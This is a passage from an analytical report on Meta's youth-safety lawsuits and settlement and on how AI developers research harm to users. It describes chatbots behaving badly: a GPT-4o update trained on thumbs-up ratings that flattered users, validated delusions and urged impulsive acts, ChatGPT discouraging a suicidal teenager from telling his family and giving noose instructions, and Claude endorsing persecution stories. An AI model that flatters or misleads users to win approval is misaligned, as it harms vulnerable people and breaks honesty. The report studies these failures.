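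Meta first tried to have the case dismissed. In a ruling published by FindLaw, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers threw out some claims but found that an alleged "yearslong public campaign of deception" about the risks fell under many states' consumer laws. Massachusetts sued separately in its own courts. Its highest court ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 does not automatically bar claims about how a company designs its product, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026). Section 230 is the law that shields websites from liability for users' posts. If the court had treated the case as one about users' posts, Meta's research on its own features might never have reached a jury.

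The federal trial began on 18 August 2026, almost five years after the leak. By the time Meta had to introduce the new protections, a girl who was 13 when the Journal's article appeared would be 18 and too old for them.

### The verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles

Two juries had already ruled against Meta in March 2026, a day apart. New Mexico accused the company of misleading the public about child safety and exposing children to sexual exploitation. State investigators had posed as children on Meta's apps and recorded what happened, so the case did not depend on internal research alone. The internal documents mainly helped the state show what Meta had known. The jury imposed $375 million in penalties under the state's consumer law, less than a fifth of the $2 billion the state had requested, according to Reason (2026).

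In the second phase of New Mexico's case, a judge considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community, and should pay for programmes to repair it. In August he ordered the company to change its products and pay a further $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, told Fortune (2026) that the multistate settlement was weaker than what New Mexico had won, which included a ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors. He has an interest in rating his own win higher, but the chatbot ban is a specific term that others can check.

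The Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in designing their apps and in failing to warn users, and awarded $6 million to a woman who had used the apps since early childhood. Internal research mattered more directly in this case because the plaintiff had to show that the companies knew or should have known of the danger. Details of the MYST study came out during the trial.

The $6 million award was tiny for Meta. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, or about $6 million every 16 minutes. The case mattered because it was a test for thousands of similar claims. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won as much, their awards would total $18 billion, more than the largest possible payment under the multistate settlement.

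Both companies said they would appeal the Los Angeles verdict. Meta also said it would appeal the New Mexico jury's verdict, and an appeal there could now cover the August order too. Higher courts may still reduce or overturn all of these awards.

### What the settlement lets outsiders check

Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories on 26 August, in the second week of the federal trial, without admitting wrongdoing. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that she first questioned the lawyers about the deal's details and raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege. Her case involved 29 states. States that had sued in their own courts, such as Massachusetts, still had to ask those courts to end their cases.

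The approval was quick, but the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) says that the negotiations had lasted more than two years. They must have begun before Meta announced Teen Accounts in September 2024, which makes it more likely that legal risk contributed to that decision.

Meta will pay the guaranteed $12.2 billion over ten years, and the average yearly payment is about 0.6% of its 2025 revenue. The restrictions on its apps probably matter more to teenagers than the money does. They include private accounts by default, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General, though California's summary doesn't mention this. The California Attorney General says Meta must also give teenagers a better way to report harmful content and respond to 90% of their reports within six hours.

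An independent auditor will assess whether Meta introduces the protections and how well they work. The auditor can examine a wide range of the company's information and take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The audits could settle some old disputes, such as whether private accounts reduce unwanted contact. However, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the auditor's term as five years, while CyberInsider reports that most of the requirements last for ten. And because the auditor reports to the states, the public will learn the results only if the states or Meta release them.

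The settlement also prohibits Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features. If Meta again announced a block on adults' messages that failed as badly as the one in 2021, the states could ask the court to enforce its order without starting a new lawsuit. This rule gives Meta a good reason to test a protection before advertising it, but no reason to study a harm it never mentions in public.

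A new research foundation may partly fill that gap. Meta says it will be independent and will receive data from users who consent. That is a reasonable way to protect privacy, but people who consent may differ from those who refuse. Suppose 10% of teenagers have trouble controlling their use, and 30% of them agree to share data, compared with 60% of other teenagers. Of every 1,000 teenagers, 30 with the problem and 540 without it would take part, so about 5% of the sample would have the problem, roughly half the true rate. Researchers can correct for some of this bias if they know enough about the people who refused, and Meta's records would help.

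By settling, Meta also kept some existing evidence out of public view. Zuckerberg had been due to testify and no longer had to. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, said she would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear more about what Meta knew (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*).

### Objections about causation and free speech

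The Los Angeles verdict is a legitimate way to resolve one woman's claim, but it is weak evidence about teenagers in general. Jurors had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was more likely than not a substantial cause of her harm, and they couldn't observe how she would have felt without the apps. Critics of the verdict can point to the deactivation experiments, which found only small average effects on adults' mood, but those experiments don't settle what happened to a woman who began using the apps as a small child.

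This objection is much weaker against claims of deception. If a company says that strangers can't message teenagers when they can, the statement is false whether or not any teenager becomes depressed. The objection is stronger when a judge orders a company to pay to repair harm across a whole state, because someone must then estimate how much of the harm the company caused. Neither Meta's surveys nor the outside experiments provide that estimate.

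The free-speech objection applies mainly to the settlement. In *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal*, Kosseff (2026) calls the settlement "jawboning", meaning that officials press a company to restrict speech they could not lawfully restrict themselves. His best example is the rule on like counts. In 2025 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked a similar provision in a California law because the state had less restrictive ways to protect minors' mental health. He also objects to limits on "age inappropriate content", which could hide useful information about drugs or eating disorders, and to age checks that threaten anonymity by requiring information about every user.

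Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Jackson that Meta's agreement to these terms largely settles the constitutional questions. Kosseff replies that Meta was hardly free to refuse, since it had warned that it might owe $1.4 trillion. Legal experts considered that figure unlikely or impossible, but according to Calvert, the states in the trial were seeking roughly $200 billion, about a year of Meta's revenue. Kosseff also argues that Meta cannot give up its users' rights on their behalf. This complaint is more serious because Ruane herself sees no clear way for those users to challenge the deal.

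Age checks are the hardest of these terms to defend on privacy grounds. Massachusetts says users won't have to submit government identification, and Meta already analyses their behaviour to choose adverts, so the added intrusion may be small for many of them. But an adult the software mistakes for a teenager may have to provide more information to lift the restrictions.

These arguments are much weaker against the auditor and the ban on misleading statements. Neither limits what users can read or write, and American law does not protect misleading commercial claims. The states could therefore have kept the terms that reveal the most about Meta's conduct even if a court had struck down the content rules.

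### Why a company might prefer not to know

Suppose the managers of a video app suspect that autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, harms teenagers' sleep. They put the chance at 50%, and a $1 million study would give them the answer. All figures in this example are invented, and dollar amounts are in millions.

If the company doesn't run the study and autoplay is harmful, injured users have a 10% chance of winning 100 in court. The expected cost is 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5. If the company runs the study, finds the harm and leaves autoplay on, lawyers can show the study to a jury. That raises the users' chance of winning to 40% and the award to 200, because jurors are harsher on a company that knew about the harm. The expected cost is then 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 200 = 41.

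If they instead switch autoplay off after finding harm, they lose 20 in revenue and still face an expected 5 in claims for the damage already done. This option costs 1 + 0.5 × (20 + 5) = 13.5. The table compares these costs with those under two other legal rules.

| Company's choice | Courts can use the study | Courts can't use the study | Courts also penalise failing to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs no study | 5 | 5 | 20 |
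| Runs it and ignores any harm | 41 | 6 | 41 |
| Runs it and fixes any harm | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

When courts can use the study, ignoring a bad result costs by far the most and running no study costs the least. On these figures, liability discourages research, and it discourages the worst companies most. Managers who would ignore a bad result save 36 by not running a study, compared with 8.5 for managers who would act on one.

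If research were kept out of court, a study would add only its own cost of 1, so the company would have little financial reason to avoid doing one. But ignoring the harm would then cost 6 and fixing it 13.5, so the company would have no financial reason to act on what it found, and more of such research would do little for teenagers.

In the last column, courts raise the chance of losing from 10% to 40% for a company that had good reason to investigate and did not. Running no study now costs 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20, so the cheapest choice is to run the study and fix any harm. With these figures, even a smaller increase would make running the study the better choice, as long as the chance of losing without one exceeded 27%.

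The example probably exaggerates how attractive it is for a company not to study harm. A study that finds no harm can help the company win in court, and one that finds harm early can help it prevent years of claims. The company also keeps logs of what users did, which the other side's experts can analyse even if its own staff never do. But managers may care more about a scandal next year than a verdict in five years, and a study that was never done can't be leaked.

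### Whether Meta did less research

Meta tightened control of its research soon after the leak. In October 2021, the New York Times reported that Facebook was making some internal discussion groups on safety private, so fewer employees could read them. According to Jason Sattizahn, lawyers edited virtual-reality research after the leak. In September 2022, according to the Wall Street Journal, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which had examined the possible harms of new products. The company was cutting costs throughout its business at the time, so the leak may have had little to do with that decision.

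But the research continued. MYST and the 12-country survey of how well people controlled their use date from 2023, and Meta kept approving studies of safety in virtual reality. The evidence therefore points more to a change in who could propose studies and read their results than to a collapse in the number of studies.

Liability doesn't explain everything that happened to the research. Facebook dropped Project Mercury, its deactivation study, in 2020, before Haugen copied any documents and before the company faced the states' lawsuit or a jury. Some managers were evidently reluctant to pursue bad news even when the legal risk was much lower.

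There is much less evidence from after the March 2026 verdicts. At the Tennessee trial in August, the Meta analyst who defended keeping studies internal gave a reason to publish less research, which is different from doing less. A count of the studies Meta proposed, approved and completed each year would be a far better test of whether it is doing less, provided the count included proposals that lawyers or managers had rejected. The settlement's auditor may be well placed to request one.

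### Concealment and the duty to find out

Defenders of the lawsuits answer that courts did not punish Meta for doing research. The New Mexico penalties were for breaking consumer law, and the Los Angeles jury faulted the companies for their designs and their failure to warn. In the multistate case, the research was evidence for claims about what Meta told the public and how it built its products. Brian Schwalb, the District of Columbia's attorney general, accused Meta in a statement quoted by News From The States of claiming that its products were safe when its own research "confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful".

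His description is stronger than the surveys justify, but the distinction is sound. Meta could have avoided much of the deception claim by publishing its results or by saying less about safety. It could have weakened the claims about design by making teenagers' accounts private in 2020. In the example, acting on a bad result costs a company about a third as much as ignoring it.

This reply is only partly reassuring, because a company that never runs a study has no findings to contradict in public. American law partly addresses this problem. In a negligence case, a company is liable for dangers it should have known about, and courts expect manufacturers to test their products and know them as an expert would. The Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. Courts can also treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it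 was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it.

But these rules are hard to use against an app. To show that a company should have found a harm, plaintiffs must usually show what a proper study would have found, and the company may be the only one with the data to run it. Some laws even give companies a reason to avoid finding out, as children's privacy rules did for Meta with the number of young children using its headsets. The settlement partly removes that reason on Facebook and Instagram by requiring Meta to detect and remove users under 13.

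### Rules that require companies to look

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to minors and to mental well-being. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and publish reports. These duties apply whether or not anyone sues. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, 6% of its 2025 revenue would be about $12 billion, nearly as much as the settlement guarantees over ten years.

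An assessment of this kind forces a company to look for harm, but the company still chooses how hard to look. It can describe its safety features at length and measure very little. Campaign groups made this complaint about the first reports, which platforms published in late 2024. A regulator could demand specific measurements, such as the share of teenagers who received an unwanted sexual advance in the past week. Béjar's survey showed that a company can collect that figure.

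Since October 2025, the Act has also let approved outside researchers request data that a platform does not publish, if they need it to study the risks the Act covers. A national regulator checks each request. For Meta this is the Irish regulator, because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. The platform can ask for changes to the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

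Such access would have made it much harder for Facebook to control the evidence on reshares or recommendations, because the company already logged that activity. It would have revealed less about how teenagers felt. A platform can also object that it does not have the requested data, as it could if it had never surveyed its users. Access to data does not let outsiders run A/B tests either. The right also needs enforcement. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain even public data.

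Drug companies face stricter rules, partly because of a similar scandal. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing studies in which its antidepressant paroxetine failed to help children and teenagers and raised concerns about suicidal behaviour. The company settled for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. Since 2007, US law has required sponsors of most trials beyond the earliest stage to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and normally to report results within a year of collecting the main data.

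If Facebook had registered in advance what would count as a failed pilot for Project Mercury, outsiders could now check its reason for stopping the study. Registration would not guarantee publication, though. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41% of the drug and device trials they checked had reported their results on time.

Registration alone could also make the incentive problem worse. A drug company can't sell a new medicine without trials, so it accepts the duty to register them. But Meta can launch a feature without studying its harms, and if it had to register every such study, it might run fewer. Registration is more promising when a rule also requires the research. For example, a regulator could require companies to measure sleep and unwanted contact, as well as time spent, in any large A/B test on teenagers, and to register these measures before the test begins.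 Companies would run most of these tests anyway to improve their products, so the extra cost would be modest.

Such a rule would face a legal obstacle in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld a block on the part of a California law that required companies to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. The court thought the state was probably breaking the law by forcing companies to express opinions about speech. A requirement to count night-time sessions or messages from strangers might survive a challenge more easily, because companies would have to report facts about their own products rather than judge what their users say.

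## What AI developers have done with research on harm to users

Before OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025, it tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. The company released the update even though some of its own testers had doubts, then withdrew it within days. No law required OpenAI to measure flattery before the release. OpenAI has publicly explained its reasoning and employees have given reporters their own accounts, so outsiders know more about this decision than about almost any other an AI developer has made about harm to users.

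### The flattering update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them against the facts or their interests.

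The weights matter here much as they do in Facebook's feed. In an invented example, a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer earns 8 points from the main signal and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer earns 6 points and has an 80% chance. If a thumbs-up is worth 5 points, the frank answer scores higher on average, 10.5 to 10. If it is worth 10 points, the flattering answer scores higher, 14 to 13, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

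OpenAI's A/B tests could not catch this, because they judged the model by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and users' approval had already helped to shape it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Four of them said that users preferred the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

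Before a release, experienced staff also talk to the model and report their impressions. Some said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few people's impressions. They went with the numbers, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

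The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three unnamed employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but OpenAI has an interest in describing the warning as vague.

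The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Complaints came at once. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The withdrawal applied to all users by default, and it came far faster than most of Facebook's fixes. But it was only a partial fix. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. It remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, a less flattering model.

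OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. Facebook's leaders took almost the opposite position in 2020, when they would not launch a change to the feed if it significantly reduced engagement. Outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI has applied its new rule.

After some users protested the removal of GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI kept it available and then set a final retirement date of 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that by then 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, chose the model each day. OpenAI therefore had much less to lose by removing it.

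The flattery in April was also easy to notice because it appeared in ordinary conversations and annoyed the company's most vocal users. Someone who is slowly growing dependent on a chatbot may enjoy using it and never complain, so a developer would have to look for that harm.

### OpenAI's studies of emotional reliance

OpenAI had begun studying ChatGPT's effects on users' emotional well-being in 2024, after it introduced a more lifelike voice for the chatbot. Its researchers worked with the MIT Media Lab and published the results in March 2025, a month before the flattering update. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name, and collected 4,076 survey responses.

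Among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature, most showed any given cue rarely or never. In the top tenth, the cues appeared regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would have hidden this group.

The team also ran a trial in which it gave people ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

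*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the trial. The more time participants spent using ChatGPT each day, the lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people they were at the end. The researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable participants were at the start, but participants chose how long to talk, so something else, such as a bad month, could have caused both the long conversations and the loneliness. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain either change.

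The trial also provides little evidence about extreme use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged under 28, while some people in the worst reported cases talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day.

The safety researchers concluded that OpenAI should suggest a break to people in very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team. Three employees said that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI dropped the idea and took it up again months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

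The colleagues had a point about the study, but a reminder takes little work to add, and OpenAI could have tested one on its own users, just as Facebook could have tested remedies for body image problems. OpenAI published an unwelcome result promptly but then took months to act on it. Its reminders are now on by default, unlike Instagram's Take a Break, but people can ignore both.

### How many users show signs of crisis

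In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many people showed signs of serious distress in a given week (figures below) and reported tests of an updated GPT-5. Clinicians compared the updated model's answers with GPT-4o's, and software scored the updated and previous versions of GPT-5 on conversations chosen for their difficulty.

| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Acceptable answers, previous and updated GPT-5 |
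|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% of them is about 560,000 people. That number is uncertain because even a few mistakes can distort the count of something so rare. Suppose that 500 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. Software that detects 80% of them finds 400. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, it adds about 300 people. The total is about 700, or 0.07%, but more than four in ten of those flagged are false alarms, and the software has missed 100 real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

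The estimate does not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Some people develop psychosis whether or not they use a chatbot, and OpenAI gave no rate for similar people who don't use one. The sample also dates from after the release of GPT-5, so it can't show how many people were in difficulty while the more flattering models were the default.

The improvement in the answers is better established. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, and those who rated the answers agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory worked with Common Sense Media to compare the two models, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Most users got the new model by default, so it probably prevented many dangerous answers. OpenAI measured what ChatGPT wrote,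 not what happened to users afterwards, so whether fewer people came to harm is unknown.

Commercial pressure might undo some of this. In the same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to four employees. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality. A growth target does not prove that anyone weakened a safeguard, and people may reasonably prefer a warmer chatbot. But HH had won its tests on a similar measure, how likely users were to return daily, and the reporting does not mention a matching limit on dependence in the memo.

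### What Anthropic found about its users

In January 2026 Anthropic researchers published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who let a chatbot make judgements for them. The researchers examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models rate the conversations and summarise the patterns. The models looked for exchanges that could give users false beliefs, replace their own moral judgement, or lead them to act against their values.

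The most common severe risk was false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Some users also left personal decisions to Claude, for example by having it write romantic messages that they seem to have sent unchanged. Some later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, writing that "it wasn't me". About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

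These are mostly risks, not observed harms. The models found signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted on one in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower bound, since people rarely come back to report a regret. The ratings may also be too high. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but that counts a "moderate" case rated "severe" as agreement.

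The most important result for training is that, in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than average. The same conflict between users' approval and their interests misled OpenAI in April 2025, and it appeared at Anthropic even though the company had been testing for sycophancy for years. Conversations with these risks also became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models around then, but the researchers could not say whether the increase came from the models, a change in who gave ratings, or growing trust in AI.

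In a second Anthropic paper, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library and gave a randomly chosen half of them an AI assistant. The assisted group scored 17% lower on a quiz that everyone took immediately afterwards without AI, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who asked for explanations or checked their own understanding averaged 65% to 86%, depending on their approach, while those who mostly handed over the work averaged 24% to 39%. The programmers chose these approaches themselves, so the more curious ones might have done better anyway. The experiment also covered only one short session, so it can't show whether the difference lasts.

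### Research that OpenAI reportedly held back

OpenAI has faced more complaints about what it does not publish. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left the company in September 2025. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to a WIRED report cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. WIRED's unnamed sources said that at least one other member of the economic research team had left. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the sources also said OpenAI had become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. The head of the economic research team reports to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs and previously specialised in political damage control.

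WIRED also reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded by telling staff that the company should address hard subjects by building solutions as well as publishing research, because it was releasing the technology itself. That is a reasonable argument for doing more than publishing, but it does not explain why the company should delay publishing a finding.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had made an earlier complaint under his own name. When he left in 2024, he wrote that the publishing constraints had "become too much". He blamed the many angles from which the company reviewed its output and did not accuse it of burying a particular result.

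The most specific allegations appeared in the New York Times in 2026. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, a commentary on that article, recounts that several unnamed people told the reporter Jasmine Sun that Lehane had stopped or sidelined five projects. These were about AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the urban-rural gap in its use, how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane replied on the record that "we want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics". Sun's sources put the policy more bluntly, saying OpenAI would not release anything about a problem until it had a solution.

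If the sources are right about that rule, it amounts to suppression. Lehane's words are equally consistent with an ordinary choice about priorities. It also matters whether the researchers had results when the work stopped, which the account leaves unclear for most of the five projects. Only the project on careers was mainly about ChatGPT's effect on the person using it. None concerned mental health, on which OpenAI had published figures that were bound to embarrass it.

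Saunders contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which voluntarily published its studies of regret and of programmers' skills. The contrast is broadly fair, but he overstates how damaging the skills study was to Anthropic. He describes it as a test of junior engineers using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, but more than half of the participants had at least seven years' experience, and the assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. He also notes that Anthropic's reputation rests partly on publishing bad results, so openness can serve its business too.

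Publication alone is a poor way to rank the two companies. OpenAI is known to have withdrawn one model within days but shelved break reminders for months. Anthropic's papers describe its findings in more detail than most companies would allow, but they don't show how its managers responded. The best test would be whether Anthropic gave users' approval less weight in training after learning which conversations users approved of, and whether the severe cases then became rarer.

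### Warnings about companion chatbots

OpenAI's staff had warned about emotional dependence before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, Replika was using OpenAI's technology to offer artificial friends, and many customers fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. After an internal debate, the two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned other developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

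OpenAI acted on that warning when it concerned another company's product, but in October 2025 it announced that it would allow erotic conversations for adults in its own product. It later dismissed a safety executive who had opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by KFGO, a North Dakota radio station. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The two sides dispute both the facts and the motive, so the case is weak evidence that OpenAI punishes dissent.

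The evidence against Meta is stronger because it includes an internal document. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's rules for its chatbots permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, so the permission was not a fault that testers had missed. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said that the passages contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

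In January 2026 Reuters reported on further documents that New Mexico had filed in its child safety lawsuit. They indicated that Meta's safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots and that Zuckerberg had wanted looser rules than they did, although he also wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking documents. The state's filing has the same weakness as the school districts' brief, but the confirmed rules make its account more plausible.

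There is less evidence about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2026 The Verge quoted unnamed former employees who said that safety work there had practically ended and that Musk wanted its chatbot, Grok, to be less restrained. In January, users had used Grok to produce sexualised images of real people on a large scale. That failure is consistent with the employees' description, but it doesn't show whether anyone at xAI had measured the risk and overruled a warning.

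### What the lawsuits have revealed so far

By late March 2026, OpenAI faced more than a dozen lawsuits over deaths and other harm, and Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, had settled at least one such suit. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*, explains that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of releasing unsafe products and making them humanlike to keep people engaged. A similar argument succeeded against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles. OpenAI and Character.AI have defended their safety work, and both have added parental controls since the suits began.

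These cases rely on different evidence from those against Meta. A family can often read the conversations on a relative's account, which record exactly what the chatbot wrote. Adam Raine, a California teenager, discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he died in April 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions for a noose. Such a record is far better evidence of what the product did than a survey answer is, but it doesn't show what managers knew.

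After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, but it did not say when it had first learned this. Interviews have provided more information about its managers. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate, and Kwon said on the record that the messages put the new behaviour "on our radar". OpenAI therefore had some warning before it released the April update.

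OpenAI did not know how common the problem was. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and had not yet started looking for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI could cite this as proof that it did not knowingly ignore a widespread harm. The families' lawyers could answer that the company had the conversations, had heard Krueger's warnings and had chosen not to look. Which argument is stronger depends on what employees wrote to one another in early 2025, and outsiders will most likely learn that through discovery.

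### What company researchers choose to study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the best attempt to count what AI developers publish about harm. It compares papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with those by six American universities, dividing credit for joint papers among the institutions that wrote them. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI, about 16% of which concerned safety and reliability.

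Most of the companies' safety research dealt with work done before release, either training models to behave as intended or testing them. Even among the papers on testing, only about 15% to 35% dealt substantially with systems in use, according to two AI models the researchers used to sort them. The universities' testing papers divided in roughly the same way, so commercial motives can't be the only reason so few papers studied systems in use. Studying a product in use requires data that universities usually lack.

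Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to particular risks in use, including medical and financial uses, misinformation and attempts to influence behaviour. They found 67 company papers, or 4% of the companies' 1,527 papers on generative AI, and 217 university papers, or 6% of the universities' total. About 244 of the company papers (16%) were safety research. The 67 papers would make up 27% of that research if all of them counted as safety research, and less if some did not.

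Only six company papers concerned effects on behaviour, and none covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. This fits with OpenAI first studying its users' emotional attachment in late 2024, about two years after it launched ChatGPT. But the search for this topic used words such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasive". The titles and abstracts of the OpenAI and MIT papers use "dependence" and "well-being" instead, so the search would have missed the most relevant research any of the five companies had done. The count also ends before OpenAI's October estimates and Anthropic's two papers, and it can't include studies that companies completed but didn't publish.

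## Which parts of the precedent apply to AI developers

Applied to AI, the lesson of Meta's record is an argument by analogy:

1. Widespread use of a product reveals harms that its makers did not predict.
2. Fixing those harms often costs engagement, revenue or speed.
3. Companies facing these costs, especially if they have competitors, fix too little unless someone forces them.
4. AI developers face similar costs.
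5. Releasing AI systems and learning from their use will therefore not make them safe on its own.

Companies clearly do learn about harms from people using their products. Facebook learned about unwanted sexual advances by surveying its users, and OpenAI learned from users' complaints how badly ChatGPT flattered them. Fixing a harm has a less consistent effect on the business. Hiding like counts reduced Meta's revenue by about 1% in tests, while giving angry reactions no weight when ranking posts did not make users less active.

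Competition only partly explains why Meta fixed too little. The company also protected its advertising revenue and growth targets where rivals mattered less, so an AI developer without close rivals could behave the same way. The claim that AI developers face similar costs needs the most scrutiny, because most of them did not build their businesses on advertising and some of their safety work improves the product.

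### How AI developers earn money

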